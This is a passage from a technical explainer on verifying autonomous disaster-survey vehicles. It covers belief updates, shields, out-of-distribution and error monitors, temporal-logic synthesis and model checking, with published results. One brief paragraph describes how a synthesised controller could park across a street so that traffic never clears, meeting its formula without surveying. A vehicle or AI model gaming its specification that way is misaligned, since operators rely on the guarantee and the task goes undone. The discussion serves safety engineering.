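But the reports may not be independent. If dust hid a crack in the first picture, the same dust will probably hide it in a picture taken two seconds later. In the extreme case, the second report is a copy of the first, so the chance of damage stays at 2.3 percent and the vehicle should not cross. A vehicle that uses the formula for independent reports would cross anyway. After ten such copies, it would put the chance of damage at about 2 in 100 million, when the correct figure is still 2.3 percent.

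Partial dependence between the reports can also change the decision. If the camera has wrongly reported a damaged bridge as intact, its second report may be wrong more often than the 20 percent expected if the reports were independent. If that rate exceeds about 41 percent, two reports of "intact" leave the chance of damage above the limit. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the camera repeats an error, as well as how often it makes one.

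*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the same update, which assumes that each report depends only on the current state. Dust breaks this assumption if the state describes only the bridge. Designers can fix the model by adding dust to the state. The vehicle can also look for evidence unaffected by the dust, for instance by using radar or waiting for the air to clear.

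The vehicle's beliefs also go out of date. Suppose the chance that the bridge is damaged is 0.5 percent when the vehicle crosses, and each hour there is a 1 percent chance that an aftershock damages it. An hour later, the chance of damage is about 1.5 percent, even though the vehicle has received no new report. The vehicle has to look at the bridge again before driving home.

### What a guarantee over beliefs covers

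A guarantee over beliefs depends on the model of the sensors and events being right. If it is, at most a stated share of all cases with the same history of actions and reports are dangerous. For example, about 1 in 200 bridges with two independent reports of "intact" would still be damaged, so the reports do not prove that this particular bridge is sound.

The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. If a mission contains 100 decisions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of harm, the chance of completing the mission without harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A relief authority that wants a 1 percent limit for the whole mission has to set a limit of about 0.01 percent for each decision.

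The sensor probabilities usually come from a limited number of tests, so Scarbro and Mangal replace each probability with a confidence interval and calculate every belief consistent with the intervals. Suppose testers showed the camera 20 intact bridges and 20 damaged ones, and it reported "intact" for 19 of the intact bridges and 4 of the damaged ones. Their method gives 95 percent intervals for the probability of an "intact" report of about 0.75 to 0.999 for intact bridges and 0.06 to 0.44 for damaged ones. In the worst case, two independent reports of "intact" now leave a 3.6 percent chance of damage, and the vehicle would need five to get below 1 percent.

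These intervals allow for bad luck in a small sample, but not for a change in the sensor's error rates, unless the new rates happen to fall inside them. If the testers photographed all 40 bridges in clear air, the intervals may be wrong for a camera in a dust cloud, and more tests in clear air would only make them narrower.

The car's model of events can also be wrong. In *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Each oncoming driver is either aggressive or cooperative, and the car's planner discards any combination of driver types that contradicts what it observes. It then chooses between an ordinary driving policy and a more cautious one by simulating both. This helps when the car's estimate of a driver's type is wrong,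 but the planner has no hypothesis that fits a driver who is neither type, such as one who stops and reverses.

The most serious failure occurs when the true state is missing from the model. Suppose the designers included only "intact" and "collapsed" as states of the bridge, and the earthquake has shifted its piers so that the deck looks whole but will not carry the vehicle. The model gives this state a probability of zero, and because the update multiplies probabilities, it stays at zero whatever the sensors detect. Dividing by N then distributes all the probability among the states in the model. Each picture of an unbroken deck moves the belief closer to 100 percent "intact", so the vehicle becomes more confident in a wrong answer as it collects evidence.

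If the deck sags in a way that would be rare for both an intact bridge and a collapsed one, N is very small, and a program could treat this as a sign that the model is incomplete. But if the deck looks normal, N is normal too, so the program would get no such sign.

Designers can also add a state called "other fault" and give it a prior probability, say 2 percent, taken from "intact". If they assume that a bridge with an unknown fault looks just like an intact one, the chance of that fault never falls below 2 percent, no matter how many pictures the vehicle takes, and a vehicle that accepts at most a 1 percent chance of danger never crosses. If they assume that the camera would report such a bridge as "intact" only half the time, three independent "intact" reports bring the total chance of danger below 1 percent. The decision therefore depends on how often the camera would report a bridge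 with an unknown fault as "intact", which nobody can measure without knowing what the fault is.

### How hard it is to plan with beliefs

Even with a perfect model, computing the best plan can be impractical, because the right action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, or about a trillion.

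If a mission has no fixed end, finding the best plan is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that finding a nearly optimal plan is also undecidable.

The survey vehicles have limited batteries, so their missions have a fixed end. This makes the planning problem decidable but still very hard. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) review the known results in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. Exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Approximate planning is also hard.

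Planning is harder still when two vehicles each have their own observations. The drone may have seen that the bridge is down while the ground vehicle, out of radio contact, has not. Each vehicle's plan then has to allow for what the other may have seen. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

These results concern the worst case, and some real problems are easier. Dobson and colleagues prove that approximate planning becomes much faster if the sensors satisfy a condition they call decodability. Sensors are decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single report is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For the bridge, a planner that always believes the camera will be right 95 percent of the time if the bridge is intact and 80 percent if it is damaged,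 so ρ is at least 0.8. After a few reports, at least one guess was almost certainly right, and the planner can keep a short summary of recent history instead of the full history. Designers can compute the highest ρ for their sensors in polynomial time.

The whole town is much less decodable than one bridge. If ten yes-or-no facts are out of the camera's view, 1,024 states produce the same picture, and any method of guessing the state will have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right for at least one of them. The running time in Dobson and colleagues' theorem has 1/ρ in an exponent, and 1/ρ is at least 1,024 here, so their algorithm would be too slow to use.

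Spreading hazards increase the number of states a planner must consider. Lu and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties*, considered a rescue robot that must visit several places while fire or toxic gas spreads across a map divided into cells. Each cell is either hazardous or clear, so a map of only 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰. Lu and Kamgarpour avoided planning for every pattern by simulating how the hazard might spread from its starting pattern and choosing the path most likely to stay clear of it. In their case studies, this gave safer paths than a planner that changes course only when it finds its way blocked. The method must be given a model of how the fire or gas spreads.

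A safety case should not depend on the vehicle having found the best plan. It is often easier to check each action just before the vehicle takes it.

### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks any proposed action that could lead to a forbidden state. Carr and colleagues describe a shield that ignores probabilities and keeps only a list of the states that are still possible, called the belief support. It allows an action only if, whatever the sensors report next, the vehicle can still avoid the forbidden states and reach its goal. The goal requirement matters because a vehicle can enter a dead end, such as an alley too narrow to turn in, without yet doing any harm.

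Carr and colleagues give an example relevant to disasters, in which switching on a light is useful and safe in most situations but not during a gas leak. A program that learns by trial and error might discover this only by causing an explosion. A shield prevents it from trying the light while a leak is possible. In their simulations, learning programs without a shield made unsafe choices, sometimes even after training.

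The guarantee holds as long as the model contains every transition that can occur. The designers don't need to know how likely each transition is, which is useful after an earthquake, when nobody has reliable probabilities. But if a street can flood and the model doesn't include flooding, the guarantee doesn't hold.

A shield of this kind would never let the ground vehicle cross the bridge. The camera sometimes reports a damaged bridge as "intact", so the bridge could still be damaged after any number of "intact" reports. The shield has to take probabilities into account to allow the crossing.

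Scarbro and Mangal's shield starts from a list of the actions that would be safe in each state if the vehicle could see that state. For each proposed action, it finds the lowest probability that the action is on the safe list, across all beliefs consistent with the reports and the confidence intervals. It allows the action if this probability is at least a threshold β. With β at 0.99 and the intervals from the 40 test bridges, it would block the crossing until the fifth independent report of "intact".

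Their guarantee covers a mission of H steps. Suppose the confidence intervals contain the true rates, and an action on the safe list keeps the vehicle in a safe state with probability at least γ. The vehicle then stays safe for the whole mission with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, this lower limit is only about 36 percent. The true figure may be much higher, but a safety case can rely only on what the theorem guarantees.

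The researchers compared several shields in simulation, with 200 runs for each setting. In one simulation, an aircraft steers along a runway using a camera, and in another, a vehicle crosses a grid with obstacles. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield at the setting where it had the fewest failures.

| Simulation | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
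|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | One belief, no intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Runway | All beliefs within the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | One belief, no intervals | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | All beliefs within the intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacles | Belief support only | 1–2% | 98–99% | Almost none |

On the runway, the interval shield was safer and more useful than the shield with a single belief. Among the obstacles, it cut failures by more than half, but the vehicle finished less than half as many runs. The support shield blocked nearly everything in both simulations. In a third simulation, balancing a pole on a cart, each report nearly identified the state, and the choice of shield made little difference.

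A failure rate of 25.5 percent is far too high for any vehicle near people. However, these simulations were deliberately difficult, and the figures are useful for comparing shields, not for predicting how a real aircraft would perform. Getting stuck can also be harmful for a survey vehicle, since a stopped ground vehicle can block a road and a drone cannot simply stop.

Computing time is another limit. The interval shield was practical with 16 and 50 states but not with 82 or 344, and the airport survey has far more. Sampling some of the possible beliefs is much faster, but the guarantee does not cover this method. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes how to build a shield from smaller ones, each of which tracks a limited number of possible states. For the survey, designers could give the bridge its own small shield, with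 a few states for the bridge, the dust and the vehicle's position.

### Recognising something new

Since no shield can account for a state that is missing from its model, designers want the vehicle to detect when it encounters one. Discrepancy detection compares observations with the current plan. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection compares them with the training data for the vehicle's software. The detector scores each input, such as a camera image, by how much it differs from the training data, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

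*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, distinguishes two main ways the data can change. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, as when software trained on daytime images is used at night or in dust. In a semantic shift, the things themselves or their meanings are new. The rescuers' raised fists are an example, since software trained on street scenes may have no label for that gesture.

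*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes OOD detection from two other kinds of monitoring that use similar methods. An ODD monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, and can use simple rules such as a limit on an aircraft's angle. An error monitor examines the software's internal values or its output for signs of a mistake.

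Any monitor's alarm threshold involves a tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms. Suppose an OOD detector catches 99 percent of images that show something new and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary images. A vehicle that takes two images per second on a nine-hour survey collects 64,800 images and gets about 650 false alarms, more than one a minute. If only six images show something new, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the vehicle more likely to miss some of the six.

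Real monitors do much worse than this. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested an error monitor on recorded drives. A program detected road users from laser scans, and the monitor had to identify the scans in which the program had missed at least one road user within a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 scans. The table gives the results for the best version of the monitor, except in the last row, which gives the lowest false-alarm rate of any version.

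| Scans with a missed road user that the monitor caught | Good scans with a false alarm | Number caught, out of 918 | Number of false alarms, out of 5,101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 |
| 99% | 91.9% | 909 | 4,688 |

To catch 95 percent of the bad scans, the monitor raised an alarm on nearly four scans out of five, so a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. A simpler monitor that relied on the detection program's own confidence did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this happened because scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects, including some that the program detects with high confidence. They present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as enough to assure safety by itself.

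Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. If each ordinary image had an independent 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, three in a row would do so only 1 time in 1,000. At two images per second, the third image comes one second after the first, and a drone moving at 10 metres per second flies 10 metres in that time. As with the bridge, dust can cause the same false alarm in all three images, so the real reduction may be much smaller. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes this trade-off for a monitor that tracks errors in predicting where other road users will go. The user sets the average time between false alarms, and a longer time generally means slower detection.

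### Unusual and dangerous

An unusual input may be harmless, and a dangerous situation may look ordinary. The airport survey could produce all four combinations:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks familiar** | A clear runway at noon | A silent crowd that looks like people waiting for a bus |
| **Looks unusual** | Orange haze, with the runway markings still visible | A leaking chemical tank across the taxiway |

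An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can at best separate known situations from unknown ones, but safety depends on whether the vehicle can handle the situation safely. Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers treat these two distinctions as the same and judge a system's safety by how accurately it detects unusual data. They also point out that a vehicle can handle many unknown situations safely. However, the safety case gives no assurance that it will.

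Dario and colleagues' experiment shows how much detecting OOD inputs can differ from detecting errors. They trained a program to find the runway in synthetic images from a landing aircraft, then tested it on 2,212 images of other runways, where it made an error on 20.2 percent. An OOD monitor that checked simple properties such as brightness rejected 19.1 percent of the images and caught about 20 percent of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many. The error monitor also caught about 20 percent of the errors but rejected only 10.6 percent of the images.

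With all three monitors running, the system caught 48 percent of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images, including many that the program had read correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

The OOD monitor did better when the researchers altered the images. It rejected every image with strong blur, 62 percent of which the program would have misread. But it also rejected nearly every image with slight noise, about two-thirds of which the program still read correctly. Medium "frosted" blur was perhaps the closest the test came to a dirty lens. The program misread 38.6 percent of those images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of the errors.

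Another approach is to measure the conditions that make the software unreliable and adjust confidence in it accordingly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe this for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes to measurable conditions such as light, rain and fog. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, combines these conditions with what is known about the software and its training data. As the car drives, the network uses current measurements to estimate how likely the software is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

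The same idea would improve the decision at the bridge. Suppose a dust sensor detects thick dust, and tests have shown that in such conditions the camera reports a damaged bridge as "intact" half the time instead of one time in five. A single report of "intact" then leaves a 5.5 percent chance of damage instead of 2.3 percent. This adjustment reflects how dangerous the conditions are rather than how unusual they are, which is what a safety case needs. But it covers only conditions that somebody foresaw in a hazard analysis. Designers preparing for an earthquake would probably think of dust, but if they forgot about smoke, the network's confidence would be as high in smoke as in clear air.

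### Testing for what nobody has foreseen

Testers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on ordinary missions and counting the alarms. They cannot similarly measure how often it misses things nobody has foreseen, because that would require examples, and any example they collect or describe has then been foreseen. The most dangerous examples are also the hardest to collect. Hodge and colleagues note that data on safety-critical edge cases is scarce, and that a detector's results depend heavily on which unusual samples the testers choose. Catching 95 percent of images with snow, fog and blur is almost no evidence that a detector would react to raised fists.

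Mathematical results support this caution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that under some conditions no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution data reliably, but notes that these conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that learning can be impossible even if familiar and new inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training images is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and new inputs, and no single rule works well for all of them.

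However, Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that learning is possible if every new input lies at least some known distance from all the familiar ones. The detector can then safely accept anything closer than that to a training image and flag the rest. This offers some hope for detecting a chemical tank on a taxiway, which looks very different from an empty taxiway, but little for detecting the silent crowd, which looks familiar. Hodge and colleagues list such familiar-looking cases as an open problem.

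Testers can get some evidence by withholding known categories from the detector. They might remove all pictures of excavators from the training data, retrain the software, and check whether the detector flags excavators as new. They could repeat this for fire engines, tents and so on. If it flags all 20 categories they try, they can use the same calculation as for 20 clean exercises to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses less than about 14 percent of categories. This assumes that the new things it meets in a disaster resemble the withheld categories, which were all familiar enough to have names.

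Software can also generate unusual images for training and testing, including ones close to the boundary of the familiar data. People can look at these images to find out what kinds of novelty the detector misses. Models trained on both pictures and text need less preparation. Hodge and colleagues report that one such model detected novel images close to the familiar data with over 90 percent accuracy. Researchers had to give it the names of the new categories, but no other information about them.

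Using different sensors can also help, because one may detect an anomaly that another misses. A gas sensor would detect a leak that the camera cannot, and a microphone might pick up the sudden quiet around a collapsed building. The drone's rotors would make that quiet hard to detect, so a microphone would be more useful on the ground vehicle, as long as the radio link between the two was working.

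## What can be proved about a vehicle that changes its goals

Tests of a vehicle or a detector show roughly how often it fails. A proof can rule out a failure, but only within a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Researchers have proved several properties of vehicles that change their goals, and each proof relies on different assumptions.

### Model checking and controller synthesis

Model checking is an automatic search through every state that a model can reach. Suppose the ground vehicle can be at the base, either office or the airport, its battery has 11 levels, and the bridge to the airport is either standing or down. That makes 4 × 11 × 2 = 88 states. The checker starts from the initial state and tries every action and event until it finds no new states. If a designer asks whether the vehicle can be at the airport with the bridge down, the checker finds that it can and lists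 the steps: the vehicle drives to the airport, then an aftershock brings down the bridge.

This search covers every run of the model, however unlikely, whereas a vehicle can pass all its tests and still fail in rare cases. Computing time can grow quickly, because each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Adding 20 facts could turn 88 states into about 92 million.

Designers write the conditions to check in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and ○ means "at the next step". For example, □¬(far ∧ ¬standing) means that the vehicle is never on the far bank while the bridge is down.

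Controller synthesis uses the same logic to build a controller instead of checking an existing one. The usual method, which *INPROVF* (2025) describes, treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. The program computes every state from which the robot can win no matter what the environment does. It then uses these states to build a finite automaton, a chart of what to do next after each sensor reading. If the robot cannot be sure of winning, the environment has a winning strategy, and the designer can study it to find which requirement is impossible.

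In the town, if the bridge can fall at any time, no controller can guarantee both that the vehicle surveys the airport and that it never gets stuck on the far bank, because the bridge may fall as soon as the vehicle has crossed. The designer must either drop one of these requirements or assume that a standing bridge will not fall.

According to *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), the difficulty of synthesis for temporal logic in general grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Robotics researchers therefore often use a restricted class of formulas called GR(1). GR(1) synthesis time grows only with the square of the number of states, according to *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024).

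### Free choice of goals, fixed execution

Aha's group at the Naval Research Laboratory lets the goals change freely and applies the proof one level below them. A program chooses goals using the goal lifecycle and sends commands to the vehicles. Each vehicle carries out its command through an automaton that software synthesises from a template. The template specifies where each behaviour may run and which sensor events trigger a switch to another. The vehicle also checks its own condition, such as whether it has enough fuel to reach the site. If a check fails, the automaton switches to a contingency behaviour like landing or returning to refuel.

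The formula behind each automaton has the form

φₑ → φₛ,

or "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system behaves as required". Each side can contain an initial condition, limits on how things may change from one step to the next, and conditions that must hold again and again. A simple version for the ground vehicle would be

[standing ∧ □(standing → ○standing)] → [□¬(far ∧ ¬standing) ∧ □clear ∧ □◇(surveyed ∧ home)].

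The left side is the assumption that the bridge is standing at the start and never falls. The right side requires that the vehicle never get stuck on the far bank, always keep clear of people, and finish the survey and come home. □◇ means "again and again", and a vehicle satisfies it if it finishes the survey and then stays parked at home.

If the goal changes from the airport to an office, the software fills in the template again and synthesises another automaton with the same requirement to keep clear of people, so the designers do not have to foresee which goals the vehicle will choose. This largely shows that the safety constraints hold regardless of the goal, at least for goals that the templates can express.

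However, the proof does not cover the choice of goal. If the program decides to use the drone as a radio relay above a collapsed building, the automaton will keep it at the required distance from people but will not prevent the drone's noise from disturbing the search.

### When an assumption breaks

Suppose an aftershock brings down the bridge while the ground vehicle is surveying the runway. The left side of the formula is now false, and an implication with a false left side is true whatever the right side is. The formula therefore no longer guarantees anything about the vehicle's behaviour, because the vehicle satisfies it whether it finishes the survey, drives into the river, or hits somebody.

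The fallen bridge also removes the guarantee that the vehicle will keep clear of people. That guarantee has nothing to do with the bridge, but the formula makes it depend on all the assumptions, including the one about the bridge. In practice, the automaton may still keep clear of people, but it may also have no instruction for what to do next, because the synthesis assumed that the reading "bridge down" could never follow "bridge standing". Designers can preserve more of the guarantees by proving each safety constraint separately, using only the assumptions it needs.

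Whether the safety guarantees still apply also depends on which kind of assumption breaks, and when. *Realizability Is Not Enough* explains that the controller must meet its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept to the initial and step-by-step assumptions, even if it later breaks an assumption about what will eventually happen. The ground vehicle's guarantees therefore applied until the bridge fell. If the designers had instead assumed that the operator would eventually answer a call, and the operator never did, the vehicle might wait forever, but its safety guarantees would still apply.

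A synthesised controller can even cause an assumption to fail. Suppose the vehicle has to complete its survey only if the street repeatedly clears of traffic. It could park across the street so that the traffic never clears, which would satisfy the formula and the safety constraints without any surveying. Some newer synthesis methods prevent this by requiring the controller to leave the environment able to meet the assumptions.

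Researchers have also looked for ways to recover when an assumption breaks. *INPROVF* defines a violation by the sensor readings before the robot acts, the action it takes, and the readings afterward. At the airport, this might be "bridge standing, survey the runway, bridge down". Software can check each such sequence against the assumptions, so the vehicle can at least detect that its guarantee no longer applies. *INPROVF* then uses language models to help repair the controller.

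*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* presents a framework for recovering automatically from assumption violations during a task. It also describes an earlier method that, where possible, computes in advance a strategy that tolerates temporary violations. Such a strategy could handle a truck that blocks a street for ten minutes, but not a bridge that is permanently closed.

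Sometimes no repair can preserve every guarantee. The method in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) revises the assumptions to allow the newly observed behaviour. If no controller can then meet the guarantees, it weakens the guarantees until one can. In several case studies, this consistently did better than dropping the broken assumptions and the guarantees that had become impossible. For the ground vehicle, the new assumptions would allow the bridge to be down. Coming home would then be impossible, and the method might replace that guarantee with parking off the road on the far bank.

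Designers would have to stop such a method from weakening the safety constraints, since "keep clear of people" is also a guarantee it could weaken. The repair starts only after the assumption has broken, which is too late if the vehicle was already on the bridge.

### Checking whether goals conflict

Synthesis proves that a vehicle can carry out one command safely, but a vehicle that creates its own goals may adopt two goals that it cannot achieve together. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework that checks for such conflicts. The framework is meant for underwater vehicles on long missions with very little communication.

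GRAVITAS uses a model checker as its planner. The model checker checks whether the vehicle can reach a state in which it has achieved its goals. If so, the sequence of steps it finds to that state is the plan.

In one example, a vehicle has finished a survey and has to report the results. It can send a sound signal to a friendly vessel, or it can surface and use a satellite link. No friendly vessel is nearby, but a hostile one is. The vehicle could either report or avoid the hostile vessel, but the checker finds no plan that achieves both goals. When the designers add a task that moves the vehicle away from the hostile vessel, the checker finds a plan in which the vehicle moves away and then reports.

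When there are more goals, GRAVITAS can repeatedly split the set in half to find a smallest group of goals that conflict. Suppose the drone has to photograph the runway, survey the second office, stay within radio range and be back by sunset. If the second office is out of radio range, the search would identify the conflict between surveying it and staying within range, and the drone would have to give up only one of those two goals.

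Bride and colleagues also proved that their planning model never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within three distance units of a hostile vessel. Because GRAVITAS plans with the same model, the proofs apply to every plan it makes, including plans for goals that arise during the mission.

These proofs still apply only to plans. In the paper's example, the vehicle moves from one listed position to the next in a single step, so a condition that compares positions would miss a rock halfway between two of them. Separate software turns the plan into headings and speeds, and the researchers did not verify that translation. The fault that once sent one of the Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicles far off course was at this lower level.

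The researchers ran GRAVITAS in a simulated survey of three areas. The vehicle started with 60,000 units of energy, and there was a 20 percent chance of a strong current that doubled its consumption for a time. The planner estimated that the first area would take 14,400 units, but because of a current it took 23,284, or 62 percent more. GRAVITAS raised its later estimates by the same proportion, calculated that the vehicle did not have enough energy to survey both remaining areas, and kept the more valuable one. The current then weakened, and the second survey took 17,411 units instead of the revised estimate of 27,216. The vehicle reached its recovery point.

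The vehicle can run out of energy even when the proof about its battery is correct. It survived the overrun on the first survey because it had plenty of energy left. If it had started with 20,000 units, the model would have accepted the same survey followed by a 5,000-unit trip home, since the expected total was 19,400. The vehicle would then have run out of energy before finishing the survey.

Bride and colleagues also measured planning times on a small processor of the kind installed in a customised underwater vehicle. Choosing the order of five survey areas took 0.16 seconds. When the planner also had to choose where to enter and leave each area, it took 3.2 seconds for three areas, 40 seconds for four and 291 seconds for five. An underwater vehicle moving at 5.4 km per hour covers about 440 metres in 291 seconds, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers nearly 3 km.

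For faster vehicles, the researchers suggest letting a quick, unverified planner propose a plan and running only that plan through the verified model. If the plan fails, the planner proposes another. Checking one run takes much less time than searching all of them, and the accepted plan has the same guarantee, although it may not be the best one. A relief team could use a language model as the planner, provided its plans use only tasks in the verified model.

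### Switching from an old goal to a new one

A vehicle that can pursue its old goal safely and its new goal safely may still be unsafe while switching between them. Suppose the drone is surveying an office and must stay away from the airport, where relief flights are landing. The flights stop, rescuers start work at the office, and the operator tells the drone to survey the airport and stay away from the office. The drone is now inside the new no-fly zone, and if the two zones share a border, the way out leads into the old one.

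Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, synthesise a controller that governs the switch as well as the new mission. It has to meet four conditions:

- The old mission's safety conditions hold until the controller signals that it has stopped that mission.
- All the new mission's conditions hold from the moment the controller signals that it has started.
- Once the new controller is in place, it eventually stops the old mission, loads any new software and starts the new mission.
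- A transition requirement, which the operator writes, holds throughout the switch.

The old mission's unfinished tasks lapse as soon as the new controller takes over, unless the transition requirement preserves them. For example, if the ground vehicle still had to report the fallen bridge, the operator would have to add that task to the transition requirement.

The standard transition requirement is that at least one of the two missions is always in force. The controller may have to delay the switch to meet this requirement. In one example, a delivery drone is on its way to a stop with two packages on board when the new controller takes over. The drone would have to pick up a third package there, but the new mission forbids carrying three at once. The controller follows the old mission until the drone has dropped off the first two packages, then switches.

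The standard requirement cannot be met if every position breaks the rules of one mission or the other, as could happen with the drone between the office and the airport. The operator then has to allow a gap in which neither mission applies, and restrict what the drone may do during that gap. In a similar example with two no-fly zones, Zudaire and colleagues require the drone to stay within two cells at the bottom of the map until the new mission starts.

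This gap is dangerous because a constraint in both missions does not automatically apply during the switch between them. If "keep clear of people" is in both missions but not in the transition requirement, the controller may violate it then. The synthesis would still succeed without any warning, so the operator must repeat every safety constraint in the transition requirement.

Zudaire and colleagues tried four changes of mission, two with a real quadcopter and two in simulation:

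| Change of mission | Aircraft | Locations in the model | Time to compute the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 7.4 s |
| Survey half the area because the battery is draining too fast | Simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 1.8 s |
| Stop watching for fire from two points and cover one area closely | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 36.8 s |
| Stop patrolling at height and search at low altitude for a red object | Real quadcopter | 48 | 15 s |

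In the first flight, the quadcopter was inside the new no-fly zone when the new controller took over. The controller stopped the old mission there and started the new one only after the quadcopter had left the zone. Between the two missions, the quadcopter still had to avoid two local obstacles, because the researchers had included this rule in the transition requirement.

The aircraft keeps flying its old mission while the computer works out the new controller. At 10 metres per second, it would travel 368 metres in 36.8 seconds. The new controller therefore contains a way to switch from every state that the aircraft could have reached on the old mission by then.

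The computing time could be shorter for 1,251 locations than for 48 because both simulated missions used a method that steps through the locations one at a time instead of modelling each one separately.

These demonstrations are encouraging, but the researchers checked only informally that each flight matched what they intended, and they considered one aircraft at a time. A laptop on the ground ran the synthesis, and a person wrote the new mission and the transition requirement. To do the same without radio contact, a survey vehicle would need enough computing power on board and a program to write both specifications. Nobody would be there to notice if that program left "keep clear of people" out of the transition requirement.

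### Decisions that are right given the beliefs

In all these models, "the bridge is standing" really means that the sensors report it as standing. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, make this limit explicit. They prove that a decision-making program never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe. A belief here is an entry in the program's record of the world, which may be wrong. Instead of checking

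□¬bad,

which means that nothing bad ever happens, they check

□B¬bad,

which means that the program always believes that nothing bad is happening.

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a three-by-three grid of squares for a person buried in rubble after an earthquake. Whenever the program requests sensor data, the model checker tries both possibilities, that the robot sees a person and that it doesn't. They proved that whenever the program believes the robot can leave, it also believes either that the robot has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the program never believes the robot sees a person, it eventually believes the robot has visited all nine squares.

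Neither result shows that the robot will find anybody. To prove that, the researchers had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect the person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving into squares the robot has already checked. The local official in the airport survey is probably walking about, so the same proof would not show that the survey vehicles will find the official.

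The researchers then added a second robot that lifts rubble. They verified each robot's program separately and combined the results to show that if the first robot believes it has found a person, the second eventually believes that the person is free. This proof assumes that every message between the robots arrives, so the guarantee no longer holds if the radio fails.

This approach is good at finding combinations of events that nobody foresaw. A checker that tries every combination of sensor reports would reach the case at the broken bridge where three rules conflict and show what the program does.

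Verification again takes a lot of computing time, and the checker that Dennis and colleagues used is especially slow because it runs the program's actual code. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a property that took nine hours to verify this way and 65 seconds in a checker that works on a translated model. A translation can introduce errors, so Yang and Holvoet proved that theirs preserves the meaning of the program. They tested their method on a logistics system with three mobile robots and note that earlier methods had not specifically dealt with programs with many goals.

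Proofs about decisions can be combined with proofs about motion. Other researchers had proved that cars do not collide if they keep a distance calculated from their speeds, braking power and reaction times. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control program that tries to drive at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, these results rule out collisions as long as the belief is correct. The designers of the survey drone could likewise prove one result about how quickly it can stop and another about when its program decides to descend. Even if both proofs held, the drone could still come down on a person if dust on its camera hid them.

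A proof can also show that a program meets the wrong requirement. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified a program that drives a simulated taxi. When a crash is unavoidable, the program chooses an obstacle that would cause the least physical damage to the taxi, and the proof covers every possible combination of obstacles. The simulation contained only stationary obstacles, but on a real street the same rule could make the taxi hit a pedestrian instead of a wall.

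### Re-checking the model during the mission

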